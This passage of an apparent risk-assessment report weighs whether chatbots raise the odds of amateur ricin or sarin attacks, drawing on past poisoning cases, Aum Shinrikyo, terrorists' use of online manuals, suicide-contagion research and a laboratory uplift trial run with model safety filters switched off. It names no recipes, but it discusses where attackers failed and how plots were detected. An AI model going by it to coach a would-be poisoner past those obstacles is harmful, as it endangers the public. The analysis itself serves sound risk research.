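| Letters and Senate mailroom, 2003–04 | Unknown | In one letter, to change rules for truck drivers | Ricin in the post or on site | No known illness |
| Roger Von Bergendorff, Las Vegas, 2008 | A man staying in a hotel | None established | Possession | Three and a half years in prison |
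| James Everett Dutschke, Mississippi, 2013 | A man with a local feud | Apparently to frame a rival | Posted letters | No casualties, 25 years in prison |
| Shannon Richardson, Texas, 2013 | An actress | Apparently to frame her husband | Posted letters | No casualties, 18 years in prison |

Markov's killing is the best-known case and the least like the others. A state with a laboratory and a trained assassin targeted one man. Another Bulgarian exile, Vladimir Kostov, had survived a similar attack in Paris shortly before. Bellingcat's *Use of Ricin* (2018) mentions another assassination attempt, in 1981, that failed. None of these attackers lacked instructions, so their success rate can't be used to estimate an amateur's.

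The ricin letters of 2003 and 2004 show that investigators may learn little even when they have the poison. Postal workers in Greenville, South Carolina, intercepted the first letter in October 2003. According to the Los Angeles Times (2004), its writer threatened to start "dumping" ricin if the government did not drop new rules for truck drivers. The Secret Service had a letter addressed to the White House in November 2003, and in February 2004 ricin appeared in the mailroom of the Senate majority leader, Bill Frist. At the time of the article, investigators had found no link between the Greenville letter and the Senate incident. According to a Congressional Research Service (2004) report on the Senate incident, most experts thought ricin difficult to use for mass destruction but did not rule it out as a weapon of terror.

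The threatened "dumping" never happened. We can't tell whether the writer was bluffing, lost interest or tried and failed, and those possibilities would count very differently in a model.

In two of the three 2013 cases, the sender seems to have had little interest in killing the addressee. The ADL, an American organisation that tracks extremists, describes Dutschke's letters to President Obama, a senator and a judge as an apparent attempt to frame a local rival, whose favourite phrases he copied. Blair reports that the authorities thought Richardson wanted her husband to be blamed for her letters, which CNN says held only "very low concentrations" of ricin. A letter that tests positive fully achieves this aim even if it harms nobody, so a chatbot that improved such senders' chemistry might not make them more lethal. The third suspect, Matthew Ryan Buquet, allegedly threatened a federal judge.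 A court found him unfit for trial, and the case against him ended in 2018.

Von Bergendorff came to notice because he was taken to hospital with breathing problems in February 2008. About a week later, ricin and guns were found in his hotel room. If the ricin caused his illness, he was the only casualty. Roul notes that nobody confirmed a terrorist motive. A cousin admitted knowing about the ricin and received probation.

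Many other cases are domestic. Kiesel describes a 19-year-old who planned to poison his father in 1983, until the friend helping him backed out and told the police. The Pandora Report (2013), a biodefence newsletter, describes Debora Green, a Kansas City doctor who used ricin to try to murder her husband in 1995. CNN lists a 70-year-old woman who told the FBI in 2017 that she had been testing home-made ricin on her neighbours in a retirement community. She received five years' probation.

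In one recent case that bears on substitution, Axel Rudakubana produced ricin before murdering three children with a knife in Southport, England, in 2024. Whether he counts as a knife attacker or as a ricin case with no ricin victims depends on whether cases are classified by the weapon used or by what the attacker made.

### How many people ricin has killed

Markov is the only person whom Roul, Blair or CNN describes as killed with ricin by someone else. Aquila and Sacco point out that toxicologists never definitively confirmed the poison, so even his case rests on inference. Pinson and colleagues found no known injuries or casualties in their 21 ideological cases. The medical review *Selected Political Criminal Poisonings in the Years 1978–2020* likewise describes ricin's criminal history as one of small attacks and individual victims.

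Ricin has also killed people outside this record of attacks. Aquila and Sacco searched three medical databases for detailed reports of fatal or near-fatal poisoning and found nine studies, five of which describe a death. They identify one of the five deaths as a suicide and don't attribute any of them to an attacker. That is very few studies for a worldwide search with no limit on dates, although they accepted only papers in English and could not obtain 13 of those they wanted to read. The deaths show that ricin can kill without a state laboratory behind it, so the failed plots are not evidence that home-made ricin is harmless.

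These cases give a rough success rate for people outside governments. Green used ricin on a person, and the woman in the retirement community says she did. That is two of the 40 or so of Kiesel's incidents that did not involve intelligence services, or about one in twenty. The rate could be too low, because Kiesel may know of other poisonings that she doesn't describe. It could also be too high for plotters who want to reach strangers, since both women had daily access to their targets.

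### Aum Shinrikyo

Bellingcat reports that armies studied ricin closely in the Second World War but lost interest once they had nerve agents. Ricin's record therefore can't set an upper limit on the harm sarin might do, and the record of sarin use by non-state attackers consists mostly of Aum Shinrikyo's attacks.

Aum was a religious movement with thousands of followers and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and it planned to kill on a vast scale. Its chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry, and the cult built him a plant disguised as a religious building. According to Binder, Aum carried out most of the first surge of attacks in START's database, in the early 1990s, including failed attacks with biological weapons.

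On 27 June 1994, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin at night in a residential district of Matsumoto, where judges were about to rule on a land dispute involving the cult. Seven people died within days, and several hundred needed treatment. An eighth victim, a woman who never recovered from her brain injury, died in 2008. On 20 March 1995, five members released sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. The death toll was usually given as 12 at first and later as 13, or 14 including a woman who died in 2020 after 25 years of severe disability.

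Estimates of the number injured in Tokyo range from about 1,000 to more than 6,000. The lower figure counts people in whom doctors saw clear effects of the poison, about 50 of them severely or critically ill. More than 5,000 people went to hospital, many of them frightened but with little or no exposure. Later compensation schemes recognised about 6,000 victims. Comparing injuries across attacks therefore requires knowing which kind of figure each source uses.

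With a threshold of ten deaths, Tokyo counts as a mass-casualty attack but Matsumoto does not. The two attacks killed 21 or 22 people in total, although Aum had hoped to kill thousands in Tokyo alone. The sarin used in Tokyo was impure and the delivery was crude, and according to some accounts the men carrying it lost their nerve. Aum's earlier attempts to kill the leader of a rival religious organisation with sarin failed, but it murdered one man with VX, another nerve agent, in December 1994.

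People draw opposite lessons from Aum's record. Some argue that if a rich organisation with chemists and its own factory fell so far short, one person with a chatbot will do worse. Others argue that good advice could have corrected Aum's mistakes, and that the group killed people despite them. The first argument seems stronger for the production of sarin, because Aum had money, premises and years of practice, which no chatbot supplies. The second has some force for the severity of an attack, since the attackers in Tokyo already had a working agent and a crowd.

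Sarin has also killed far more people than it did in Aum's attacks. The rocket attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013 killed several hundred people by the lower estimates. An army carried it out with military munitions, so it shows how deadly sarin can be but is not evidence that anyone else could repeat it.

### Jogalekar's argument

In *The Sarin shortcut*, an opinion article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Jogalekar (2025) argues that ricin is easy to produce but difficult to deliver effectively, while the hard part with sarin is production, because governments and suppliers control its precursors, the chemicals from which it is made. Police have uncovered more than a dozen plots to make and use ricin, but there are no publicly documented amateur attempts to produce sarin or any other nerve agent. He attributes this gap to the controls rather than to a lack of chemical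 know-how.

He then claims that AI is weakening the controls, which rely on fixed lists of named substances. He thinks AI tools could help people get around those lists. He expects nerve-agent attacks to become "marginally but consequentially more probable", though not necessarily to lead to basement laboratories or mass casualties. Even a few more successful attempts could cause serious political disruption, he argues, especially in unstable or autocratic countries. He proposes that the treaty's inspectors use the same kind of software to keep their lists up to date.

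In this report's terms, he predicts a higher success rate, and perhaps a higher attempt rate if the lack of materials now deters people from trying. He predicts no particular change in severity.

The weakest part of Jogalekar's argument is his account of delivery. He says that sarin does not require specialised methods, whereas Ackerman and Jacome count delivery as a further obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo's record supports Ackerman and Jacome, because the group had the precursors and made sarin but killed only a small fraction of the people it meant to kill. Even if Jogalekar is right that AI removes one obstacle, the others remain, including the danger to the person making the agent.

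He also infers too much from the absence of amateur attempts. Controls on precursors, fear of handling a nerve agent, or easier access to guns for someone who wants to kill a crowd could also explain it. The 2022 edition of START's main database lists sarin among the intended agents in 20 events. That total includes Aum's attacks and plots that never got past talk, so it doesn't refute him. But it means that some people have wanted sarin and never obtained it, and the database doesn't show which obstacle stopped them.

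Much of Jogalekar's evidence concerns specialist chemistry software that predicts the properties of molecules nobody has made. He argues that such tools are merging with chatbots, which would let laymen use them. Making a substance would still take much more work than predicting its properties. If the physical constraints remain, as Alexe argues, chatbots would mainly change how many plots begin and how soon the police notice them. On Jogalekar's account, they would mainly change how many plotters get past the materials stage.

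His claim is also difficult to test, because he gives no number for his "small uptick" and the starting point is zero. The ratio of attempts after to attempts before is then undefined, so any estimate for amateur sarin has to add a new term to the formula instead of multiplying an old one. If nobody outside an organisation like Aum tried to make sarin in the 30 years after the Tokyo attack, the true rate could still have been as high as one attempt every ten years, which would give a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. A single amateur attempt next year would therefore be weak evidence that AI had changed anything.

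### What the numbers allow

Roul's figure of 40 plots, taken at face value, works out to about 0.85 a year over the 47 years from 1978 to 2025. If plots arise independently and at a steady rate, the 95 per cent interval for the yearly rate is about 0.6 to 1.2.

The rate of ricin cases has probably risen. Blair wrote in 2013 that ricin events had almost doubled every decade since the 1980s, and that the first half of that year had already set a record. START's criminal collection contains about 20 ricin cases, mostly from a single decade, or nearly two a year, not counting terrorists. CNN's timeline, although only a selection, lists at least 12 American cases since 2001, compared with the eight or so that Righetti used. An average over 47 years is therefore likely to understate how often people now get caught with ricin. Some of the increase may reflect better detection and more news coverage.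 The total number of ideological plots involving chemical or biological agents has declined since about 2000, so the growth in ricin cases is not part of a general rise in chemical and biological terrorism.

For the chance that a plot causes mass casualties, the record offers a ceiling. Call that chance *p*. If all plots are alike and independent, the probability that none of 40 succeeds is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 40 times. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving gives:

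*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7.2 per cent

If each plot had more than about a 7 per cent chance of leading to a mass-casualty attack, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance that none of the 40 plots led to one. About 7 per cent is therefore the highest value that fits the record reasonably well, and the true value may be far lower.

The ceiling moves with the number of cases and with what counts as a case:

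| Cases with no mass-casualty outcome | Number | 95% upper bound on the chance per case |
|---|---|---|
| START's two collections combined | about 70 | 4% |
| Kiesel's incidents | 46 | 6% |
| Roul's plots and incidents | 40 | 7% |
| Hypothetical: only half of Roul's cases were attempts | 20 | 14% |
| Kiesel's cases in which ricin reached its target or a government mail facility | about 10 | 26% |

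The last row combines two of Kiesel's figures. In 11 per cent of her incidents, or about five, the attack came to light only when the ricin arrived, and facilities that handle federal mail intercepted it in five more. This row comes closest to a bound on severity, because the other four include people whom the police stopped long before they could hurt anyone, but it is also the loosest. The record is consistent with a one-in-four chance that ricin sent or delivered to a target would kill ten people. Nobody believes the chance is that high, because most of these cases involved letters to named individuals, which could hardly have killed ten people however good the poison was. The same is true of plots against a spouse. If only 15 of Roul's 40 cases involved someone who wanted to kill a crowd, the bound for that group is 18 per cent.

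Undetected plots affect the two estimates in opposite directions. Suppose that only half of all plots came to light, but that a mass poisoning would always have made the news. There would then have been 80 plots, so the rate would double to 1.7 a year and the upper bound per plot would fall to 3.7 per cent, leaving their product almost unchanged. In either case, 47 years without a mass-casualty ricin attack rules out, at the same level of confidence, a long-run average of more than about one every 16 years. This limit is the most dependable number here because it doesn't require a count of plots. It is still weak, and it covers only how often such attacks occur, not how many people the worst of them would kill.

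A change in the number of plots would show up sooner than a change in their lethality, but still not quickly. At 0.85 plots a year, we would expect between two and three in three years. If chatbots doubled the rate, we would expect about five. But even at the original rate, five or more plots would occur by chance in about one in nine three-year periods. News reports of "a wave of ricin plots" probably reflect this chance variation at least some of the time, as well as the extra attention that follows any famous case.

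### Why AI could break the pattern

The 7 per cent bound applies to future plots only if they resemble past ones, and the 40 failures are not as independent as the calculation assumes. If most plotters failed for the same reason, removing that obstacle would change the odds for all of them. *Medical Countermeasures against Ricin Intoxication*, a medical review from 2023, says that extracts made from the recipes in terrorist "cookbooks" would be unable to cause mass casualties. Roul writes that the known terrorist plots involved only crude material. Failures by people who followed poor instructions are weak evidence of what people with a patient and accurate adviser would do, though they are better evidence if the real obstacle was delivery or a lack of practical skill.

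Chatbots could also change the type of plotter. If they draw in more plotters but less able ones, the 7 per cent bound would still hold, but multiplying it by the old rate of 0.85 a year would no longer give a ceiling on the total risk.

Chatbots might also affect early detection, which kept many past plots from reaching a victim. In three of the five or more investigations that Pilch mentions, the suspects' online discussions or attempted purchases gave the police a chance to step in. The 19-year-old in the 1983 case needed a helper, who went to the police. Fewer people can report someone who asks software instead of a forum or a friend. Alexe makes this point about encrypted apps and models that run on a user's own computer. It is weaker for commercial chatbots, whose operators can keep records and report users. A plotter who asks a chatbot still has to acquire materials, which is when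 past plotters encountered the FBI's undercover sellers.

Ricin's history would be the wrong guide if attackers switched to other poisons, as they might. Binder's database of individual perpetrators, which goes back to 1932, includes 12 people acting alone who each killed five or more people with chemical, biological or radiological agents, 203 people in total. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Ordinary people have therefore killed on this scale without a chatbot or a degree, but apparently not with ricin. According to Blair, part of ricin's appeal comes from its fame in spy stories and the television drama *Breaking Bad*. A chatbot that pointed out how rarely ricin works could weaken that appeal and lead a would-be killer to choose a deadlier poison.

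The record since chatbots became popular is too short to show whether they have affected attack attempts or casualties. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. At the earlier rate, about three ricin plots would have been discovered worldwide between then and October 2026. If there were exactly three and none caused mass casualties, the same calculation would give an upper bound of 63 per cent on the chance that a plot causes mass casualties.

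## What happened when instructions spread before chatbots

ChatGPT is too recent for a useful before-and-after comparison, but the web is old enough for one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), somebody posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, and many other manuals followed. Within a few years, instructions for violence had become much easier to find. If a lack of instructions had been stopping many people, attempts should have risen.

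At Congress's request, the Justice Department looked into the problem and concluded that terrorist "cookbooks" were readily available, online and elsewhere, and that criminals had used them and would continue to do so. Congress then made it a crime to teach people to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. Someone who publishes a manual without that intent or knowledge doesn't break this law, so the law could not take instructions out of circulation.

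We can't infer from criminals' use of the manuals how many would have committed the same crimes without them. To estimate the effect on the attempt rate, we would need to know whether there were more attackers in total.

### Terrorists who learned online

*Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017) has the most useful figures. It covers 223 people who were convicted of terrorism in the United Kingdom, or died committing it there, between 1990 and 2014. Half of the convictions related to a planned attack and the rest to support such as fundraising or propaganda. Only 14 per cent related to a completed attack.

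Of the 223 offenders, 54 per cent had used the internet to learn about some aspect of their plans. The share rose to 76 per cent from 2012 onwards, but the number of offenders per year did not rise substantially. This suggests that people who would once have learned from a book or a comrade were now learning from a website. In an earlier study of lone attackers, Gill and Corner similarly found that the internet changed how attackers learned but did not increase their number.

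This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on the attempt rate, and it counts against a large effect but can't rule out a moderate one. The sample averages about nine offenders a year, so a 20 per cent rise lasting five years would mean 54 offenders instead of 45, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Most offenders also belonged to cells, which makes the yearly count vary even more. Better policing could have hidden a rise too, because the sample leaves out plots that the authorities stopped without a conviction. It also misses most of the wave of Islamic State activity that began in 2014.

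The true share is probably higher than 54 per cent, because Gill and colleagues relied mostly on press reports and recorded a "no" whenever they lacked enough information for a "yes". Some of the later increase may reflect journalists writing more about suspects' computers. British law also makes it an offence to collect information useful to terrorists, so some people may be in the sample because they downloaded a manual. Downloading material doesn't mean that someone learned from it. One offender had 17,779 files of ideological material, arguably more than anyone could absorb.

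The study has no comparison group of people who read the same material and did nothing, so we can't calculate the share of readers who became attackers. That share would be the closest historical equivalent of the conversion rate for chatbots.

Gill and colleagues found that lone attackers had 2.64 times the odds of having learned online compared with members of a cell, which they attribute to lone attackers having nobody to pool skills with. (The article's summary has this the other way round, but the explanation only makes sense for lone attackers.) People who planned to use a home-made bomb also learned online more often than those who chose simpler methods. These odds ratios are larger than the corresponding ratios of probabilities. For example, plotters against government targets had 4.5 times the odds of having learned online. Since 83 per cent of them had done so, this implies about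 52 per cent of other plotters had too, so plotters against government targets were about 1.6 times as likely to have learned online.

A lone ricin maker fits this profile, since he has a technical task and no one to ask. But most of those who learned online did not use the internet as a substitute for personal contact, and they were more likely than other offenders to have met fellow extremists face to face.

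About 14 per cent of the offenders in the study decided on violence after seeing something online, and 10 per cent used the internet to get past an obstacle in planning an attack. The first figure corresponds roughly to the attempt rate and the second to the success rate. In two of the study's examples, the internet's reported effect was on motive. Roshonara Choudhry, the example given for the first group, stabbed the MP Stephen Timms in 2010. She was moved by a preacher's video and needed no technical instructions. Ian Davison, who in the same year became the first Briton convicted of producing a chemical weapon, ricin, is an example of someone who went online to have his existing views reinforced.

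### Al-Qaeda had both the wish and the recipes

Al-Qaeda wanted to use poisons, and it could teach its recruits in person. *Does intent equal capability?* (Salama and Hansell, 2005) describes numerous media reports of its attempts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) agents, and its expressed willingness to kill thousands of civilians. The Jamestown Foundation's *Three Explanations for al-Qaeda's Lack of a CBRN Attack* says that al-Qaeda's Afghan camps taught poison recipes before the fall of the Taliban, and cites a video showing that the group had made a gas capable of killing. Yet al-Qaeda's central organisation never carried out a successful poison attack in the West.

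The Jamestown Foundation judges that al-Qaeda was clearly capable of small attacks. If so, a lack of instructions can't explain why it carried out none. It may have preferred bombs, or considered a small poisoning too minor after September 11, but neither reason would apply to someone who wants to poison a colleague. The case is therefore better evidence about organisations that can choose other weapons than about isolated amateurs.

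Stenersen (2008), in *The Internet: A Virtual Training Camp?*, found a vast amount of training literature on jihadist websites but few organised efforts by al-Qaeda to train anyone through them, although many people had expected the internet to replace the camps after they closed. She describes the web as a "resource bank" that sympathisers ran and used largely by themselves. *How did Europe's Global Jihadis Obtain Training for their Militant Causes?* (2008) reports that European terrorists still wanted military-style training in combat zones, and that many went to Pakistan or elsewhere for it despite the danger.

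The people who travelled would have had less reason to take that risk if reading online manuals had been enough. But some may have gone for the fighting, the company or the prestige, so their journeys only partly reflect what they thought of the manuals.

### Why written steps fail in untrained hands

A baker who reads "knead until smooth" in a bread recipe knows what that feels like. A beginner doesn't, and if his loaf comes out flat, he can't tell whether the yeast, the kneading or the oven was to blame. Written instructions leave out much that an expert does without thinking. They also describe what should happen, whereas a novice mostly needs help with what has gone wrong. This is the problem of tacit knowledge, and better writing solves only part of it.

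Kenney's *Beyond the Internet* (2010) applies the idea to terrorism, using two Greek terms. *Techne* is abstract technical knowledge that an author can break into explicit steps, and *mētis* is practical know-how gained by doing. Kenney argues that the internet spreads *techne* well but *mētis* badly, which would help explain why terrorists had used it so little for training.

His evidence comes from five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, which he summarises in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010). He interviewed militants and dozens of police and intelligence officers. He writes that the doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007, despite their medical degrees, lacked the bomb-making skill of the petty criminals who had attacked London's transport system two years earlier, killing 56 people, including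 themselves.

The comparison is complicated by the fact that two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan. Gill and colleagues use the 2007 attacks as an example of plotters who got past an obstacle with online research, while the other study treats the same plot as a failure for lack of skill. Both can be right, because the research helped the plotters reach the point of attacking, but their bombs then failed. Such help raises the attempt rate without necessarily raising the number of deaths.

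Much of what Kenney calls *mētis* is local knowledge. Two of the men first chosen as pilots for the September 11 attacks were veteran fighters, but they struggled to rent a flat in California and learn English, and al-Qaeda replaced them with men who had lived in Germany for years. A poisoner who grew up in the country he attacks already has this local knowledge, but he lacks laboratory skill, which he has to develop through practice.

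Militants who build and test weapons risk being noticed by neighbours, suppliers or the police, but without practice they stay clumsy and make mistakes that an alert officer may notice. Kenney calls this a dilemma for militants. It has probably protected the public more than any shortage of manuals.

### A page and an adviser

A chatbot differs from a manual mainly in how it can help a reader who gets stuck. Someone who doesn't understand a step in a manual must find another source or give up. A chatbot can rephrase the step, explain a term, and suggest what went wrong when the reader describes a failure. This puts some tacit knowledge into words when the reader needs it.

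The chatbot still depends on the user's description. A novice who doesn't know which details matter will leave some out, and a chatbot that can't see or handle the material may not ask about them. A human teacher beside him would notice them. The chatbot also can't practise for him, though good answers might reduce the number of failed tries and so the chance that the police notice him. If the same answers kept more people going until they reached the practical stage, the police would have more people to catch.

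Before chatbots, the closest thing to such an adviser was the online course. Stenersen (2013), in *'Bomb-making for beginners'*, studied "e-learning courses" in which jihadists tried to help others learn. Few people took an active part, but the courses attracted wide interest, which she interprets as demand for more of them. Some onlookers may have stayed silent because they feared that the teacher or a fellow student was a police officer. They might have joined in if the teacher had been a chatbot, which seems more private, but other onlookers were probably just curious.

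### When instructions change the method but not the total

Suicide is common enough for researchers to measure changes after instructions appear. Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (New England Journal of Medicine, 1993) examined deaths in New York City in the year after the publication of a suicide manual. Suicides by a method the manual described rose substantially, but neither suicides by other methods nor the overall suicide rate changed significantly.

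This result does not prove substitution, though people often read it that way. Suppose a city has 600 suicides a year, and deaths by one rare method rise from 10 to 35. Chance alone would almost never produce such a jump in that method. But if all 25 deaths were additional, the total would rise only from 600 to 625, and totals of that size commonly differ by 35 or more from one year to the next. If all 25 people had switched from other methods, the fall in those methods would be just as hard to see. With data from one city over one year, researchers can show that a method spread, but they can hardly tell whether people switched to it or additional people died.

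The evidence over longer periods is less reassuring. *Suicide epidemics* examined three episodes in which a new method became popular, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan, and found that overall suicide rates generally rose as well. The study assumes that 30 per cent of the people who used the new methods would not otherwise have died by suicide, and that the rest switched from other methods. The 30 per cent figure comes from the fall in suicides after an older method became unavailable. On that assumption, the new methods added between 205 and 312 deaths a year.

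A time-trend analysis of suicide in East and Southeast Asia from 1995 to 2011 found that the overall rate rose as one new method spread in Hong Kong, in Taiwan and among Japanese women. Among Japanese men, however, suicides by other methods fell as the new one spread, which suggests that men were switching methods.

Evidence from making a method harder to use also suggests that many people do not switch to another. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, examined 29 measures that restricted access to poisons. The median fall in suicides by the restricted poison was 1.18 per 100,000 people. If everyone had switched, suicides by other methods should have risen by about as much, but their median change was close to zero. However, suicides by other methods varied so much from place to place that the review could have missed some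 switching.

### Publicity without instructions

A new manual also gets news coverage, so the New York study can't separate the effect of the book's instructions from the effect of its publicity. Other research shows that publicity alone can raise suicides. *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* found that teenage suicides rose by about 7 per cent after such stories, and adult suicides by less than half a per cent. The rise was larger when more networks carried a story. General features about suicide had as much effect as reports of a particular death, so the effect didn't depend on viewers learning how someone had died.

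Publicity can also steer people towards a method. Suicides rose by 10 per cent in the months after the actor Robin Williams died in 2014, according to *Suicides Spiked After Death of Robin Williams*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health. Suicides by the same method rose by 32 per cent and those by all other methods by 3 per cent. These figures imply that the method accounted for about a quarter of suicides beforehand and roughly three-quarters of the increase.

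| Setting | What spread | Deaths by that method | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, year after a manual appeared | Instructions and publicity | Rose substantially | No significant change |
| England and Wales, 1919–35 and 1975–92 | A new method | Rose | Generally rose, less in the later period |
| Taiwan, 1999–2006 | A new method | Rose | Rose, the largest increase of the three episodes |
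| Japanese men | A new method | Rose | Partly offset by a fall in other methods |
| United States, 2014 | Publicity | Rose 32% | Rose 10% |

In Taiwan, the new method began to spread before newspapers covered it much. A study of press reports and suicides there found that coverage and deaths then both rose sharply, and that coverage peaked first. Deaths by the method stayed high after coverage fell in early 2002, probably because people still knew about it.

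These findings apply only partly to attacks on others. They show that describing a method can increase its share of deaths, and that publicity can prompt people to act without teaching them anything, but the size of these effects doesn't carry over. Many more people consider suicide than murder by poison, their motives are different, and they don't have to get past a victim or the police. Ricin also has to be produced first, and many people fail at that step. Someone who switches suicide methods may die either way, but an attacker who switches from a gun to ricin will usually kill fewer people.

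Imitation may partly explain the three ricin-letter cases in the spring of 2013, since news of the first had spread widely before the other two suspects mailed their letters. One cluster is weak evidence, but it suggests that coverage of chatbots could matter more than the chatbots themselves. A widely reported story that a chatbot had explained ricin to a killer would reach many people who had never thought of asking one about it.

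### The "already on the internet" argument

In 2023, a small study of whether language models could help someone obtain a pandemic virus set off an online argument. Sceptics argued that a chatbot adds very little, because hardly anyone wants to carry out such an attack, and those who do can either find and follow a technical paper without a chatbot or would fail even with the paper.

The other side replied that there are people between these two groups. Educated people who read all day underestimate how hard it is for others to find and understand papers, and would-be killers vary in ability as much as anyone else. A future model might lead an unskilled person through a task he never really understands.

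The sceptics' best answer was that the real obstacles are skill and equipment, which slightly more elaborate instructions don't supply. They also pointed out that the models in the study made mistakes only an expert would catch, but this objection concerned the models of 2023 and weakens as models improve. The argument about skill and equipment doesn't depend on the model, and Kenney's work supports it. Controlled trials are the way to measure how far a chatbot's help can make up for missing skill.

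The reply to the point about few willing attackers was that a contagious virus could do so much harm that even a few would be too many. That argument does not apply to ricin or sarin, which are not contagious. If only a handful of people want to use them, the extra deaths will probably be few.

But many more people may want to cause harm than try to, and here the other side had a stronger argument. Someone who wants to cause harm might spend a couple of hours with an unrestricted chatbot and come away convinced that he has found a feasible method. Suppose 10,000 people in a country would like to poison somebody, and each year one in a thousand of them believes he can and makes an attempt, which gives ten attempts. If chatbots convince one more in every thousand to try, attempts double to twenty, although 99.8 per cent of these people still do nothing.

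No study of manuals tests this directly. Lentzos and colleagues describe an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which, within an hour, chatbots gave undergraduates an outline of how to obtain a pandemic virus. The exercise showed how quickly students could collect the information, but nobody measured whether they then thought they could obtain the virus, and students in a classroom exercise had no wish to.

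The flat number of British offenders is the best historical evidence for the sceptics, since an enormous increase in access to instructions had no obvious effect on how many people took part in terrorism. But the web mainly made instructions easier to find, and did less to help readers who couldn't follow them. If most people gave up because they couldn't follow the instructions, we can learn little from the web years about what happens when a chatbot patiently answers their questions.

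## What controlled trials and model tests measure

Researchers can test directly whether a chatbot's answers help beginners more than a web page does. In an uplift trial, they randomly assign people to work on a task either with a chatbot or with the internet alone, and compare how many in each group succeed. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally able and motivated, so a large difference in results is probably due to the chatbot. The studies of manuals and websites did not compare randomly assigned groups.

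A controlled trial can measure how often attempts succeed but not how often people make them, because the organisers ask every participant to try and often pay them. It also tests only some of the steps a successful attack requires, since nobody can ethically run a trial to the point where a working agent reaches a victim. Researchers either give participants harmless laboratory tasks or ask them to write a plan, which experts then grade.

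### A trial in a real laboratory

The largest public laboratory trial is Active Site's, whose results forecasters tried to predict. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use the internet with all known language models blocked. The other half could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants received safety training and a short course on using language models but no other teaching, and nobody told them which materials they needed. The staff who scored their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

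The tasks were harmless versions of the work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with chatbots either cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

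The chatbot group did better on four of the five tasks (the five were the three core tasks and two others). The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with chatbots and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant, at 79.7 per cent with chatbots and 62.5 per cent without. That comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who quit, and having a chatbot may have affected who quit.

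After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was 85.5 per cent. For the whole core sequence, the estimated ratio was 1.32. These are the best available figures for the effect of mid-2025 chatbots on beginners' laboratory work, but the analysis was not the trial's planned test, and the interval includes no effect.

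Chatbots had a more consistent effect on how far people got. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks, a larger share of the chatbot group than of the control group completed the step. People who failed at a later step might have succeeded with a few more weeks, but Hong and colleagues could not test this because the laboratory closed to everyone after eight weeks.

Their records also show why the help was limited. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the beginners couldn't tell. People who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot or other resource, which fits the idea that tacit knowledge is easier to pick up by watching than by reading.

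In a survey, people with chatbots became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the chatbots were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped. If would-be poisoners are similar, this could affect the attempt rate, since some might start because they believe a chatbot will help and some might give up after using one. This is only weak evidence, because the participants were paid volunteers doing lawful work.

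### The sample-size problem

Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of 18.8 per cent without chatbots and 40.4 per cent with them. Only about 6 per cent succeeded, so the trial was too small. They calculated that it had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would be a rise from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

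*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the success rate without the chatbot and *p*₂ the rate with it. The constant 7.85 reflects two conventional choices. If the chatbot makes no difference, the trial should have only a 5 per cent chance of finding one (5 per cent significance), and if the difference is real, it should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it (80 per cent power). For a rise from 5 to 10 per cent:

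*n* = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430

That means about 860 people in total, more than five times as many as took part in Hong's trial. The rarer success is, the more people it takes to detect a doubling:

| Success without chatbot | Success with chatbot | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | about 40 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

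A smaller effect is even harder to detect. If chatbots multiplied a 5 per cent success rate by 1.42, Hong's central estimate, the rate would rise to 7.1 per cent, and a trial would need about 2,000 people per group to detect the difference.

Five per cent is also roughly the success rate that Kiesel's ricin incidents suggested for people outside governments. If a chatbot doubled that rate, most trials so far would probably have reported "no significant difference". Researchers need fewer participants if they measure something more common than success, such as steps completed or points scored on a written plan, but they then have to guess how much an extra step or point matters in a real attack.

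### Why the virus result carries over poorly to poisons

Making ricin or sarin doesn't involve designing and assembling DNA, the task on which the chatbots made so many mistakes. The trial's results on a series of difficult biological tasks could therefore understate how much chatbots help someone make a poison. They could also overstate it if beginners with a search engine already get as far as their manual skill and equipment allow. We can't tell which without a trial on comparable chemical work.

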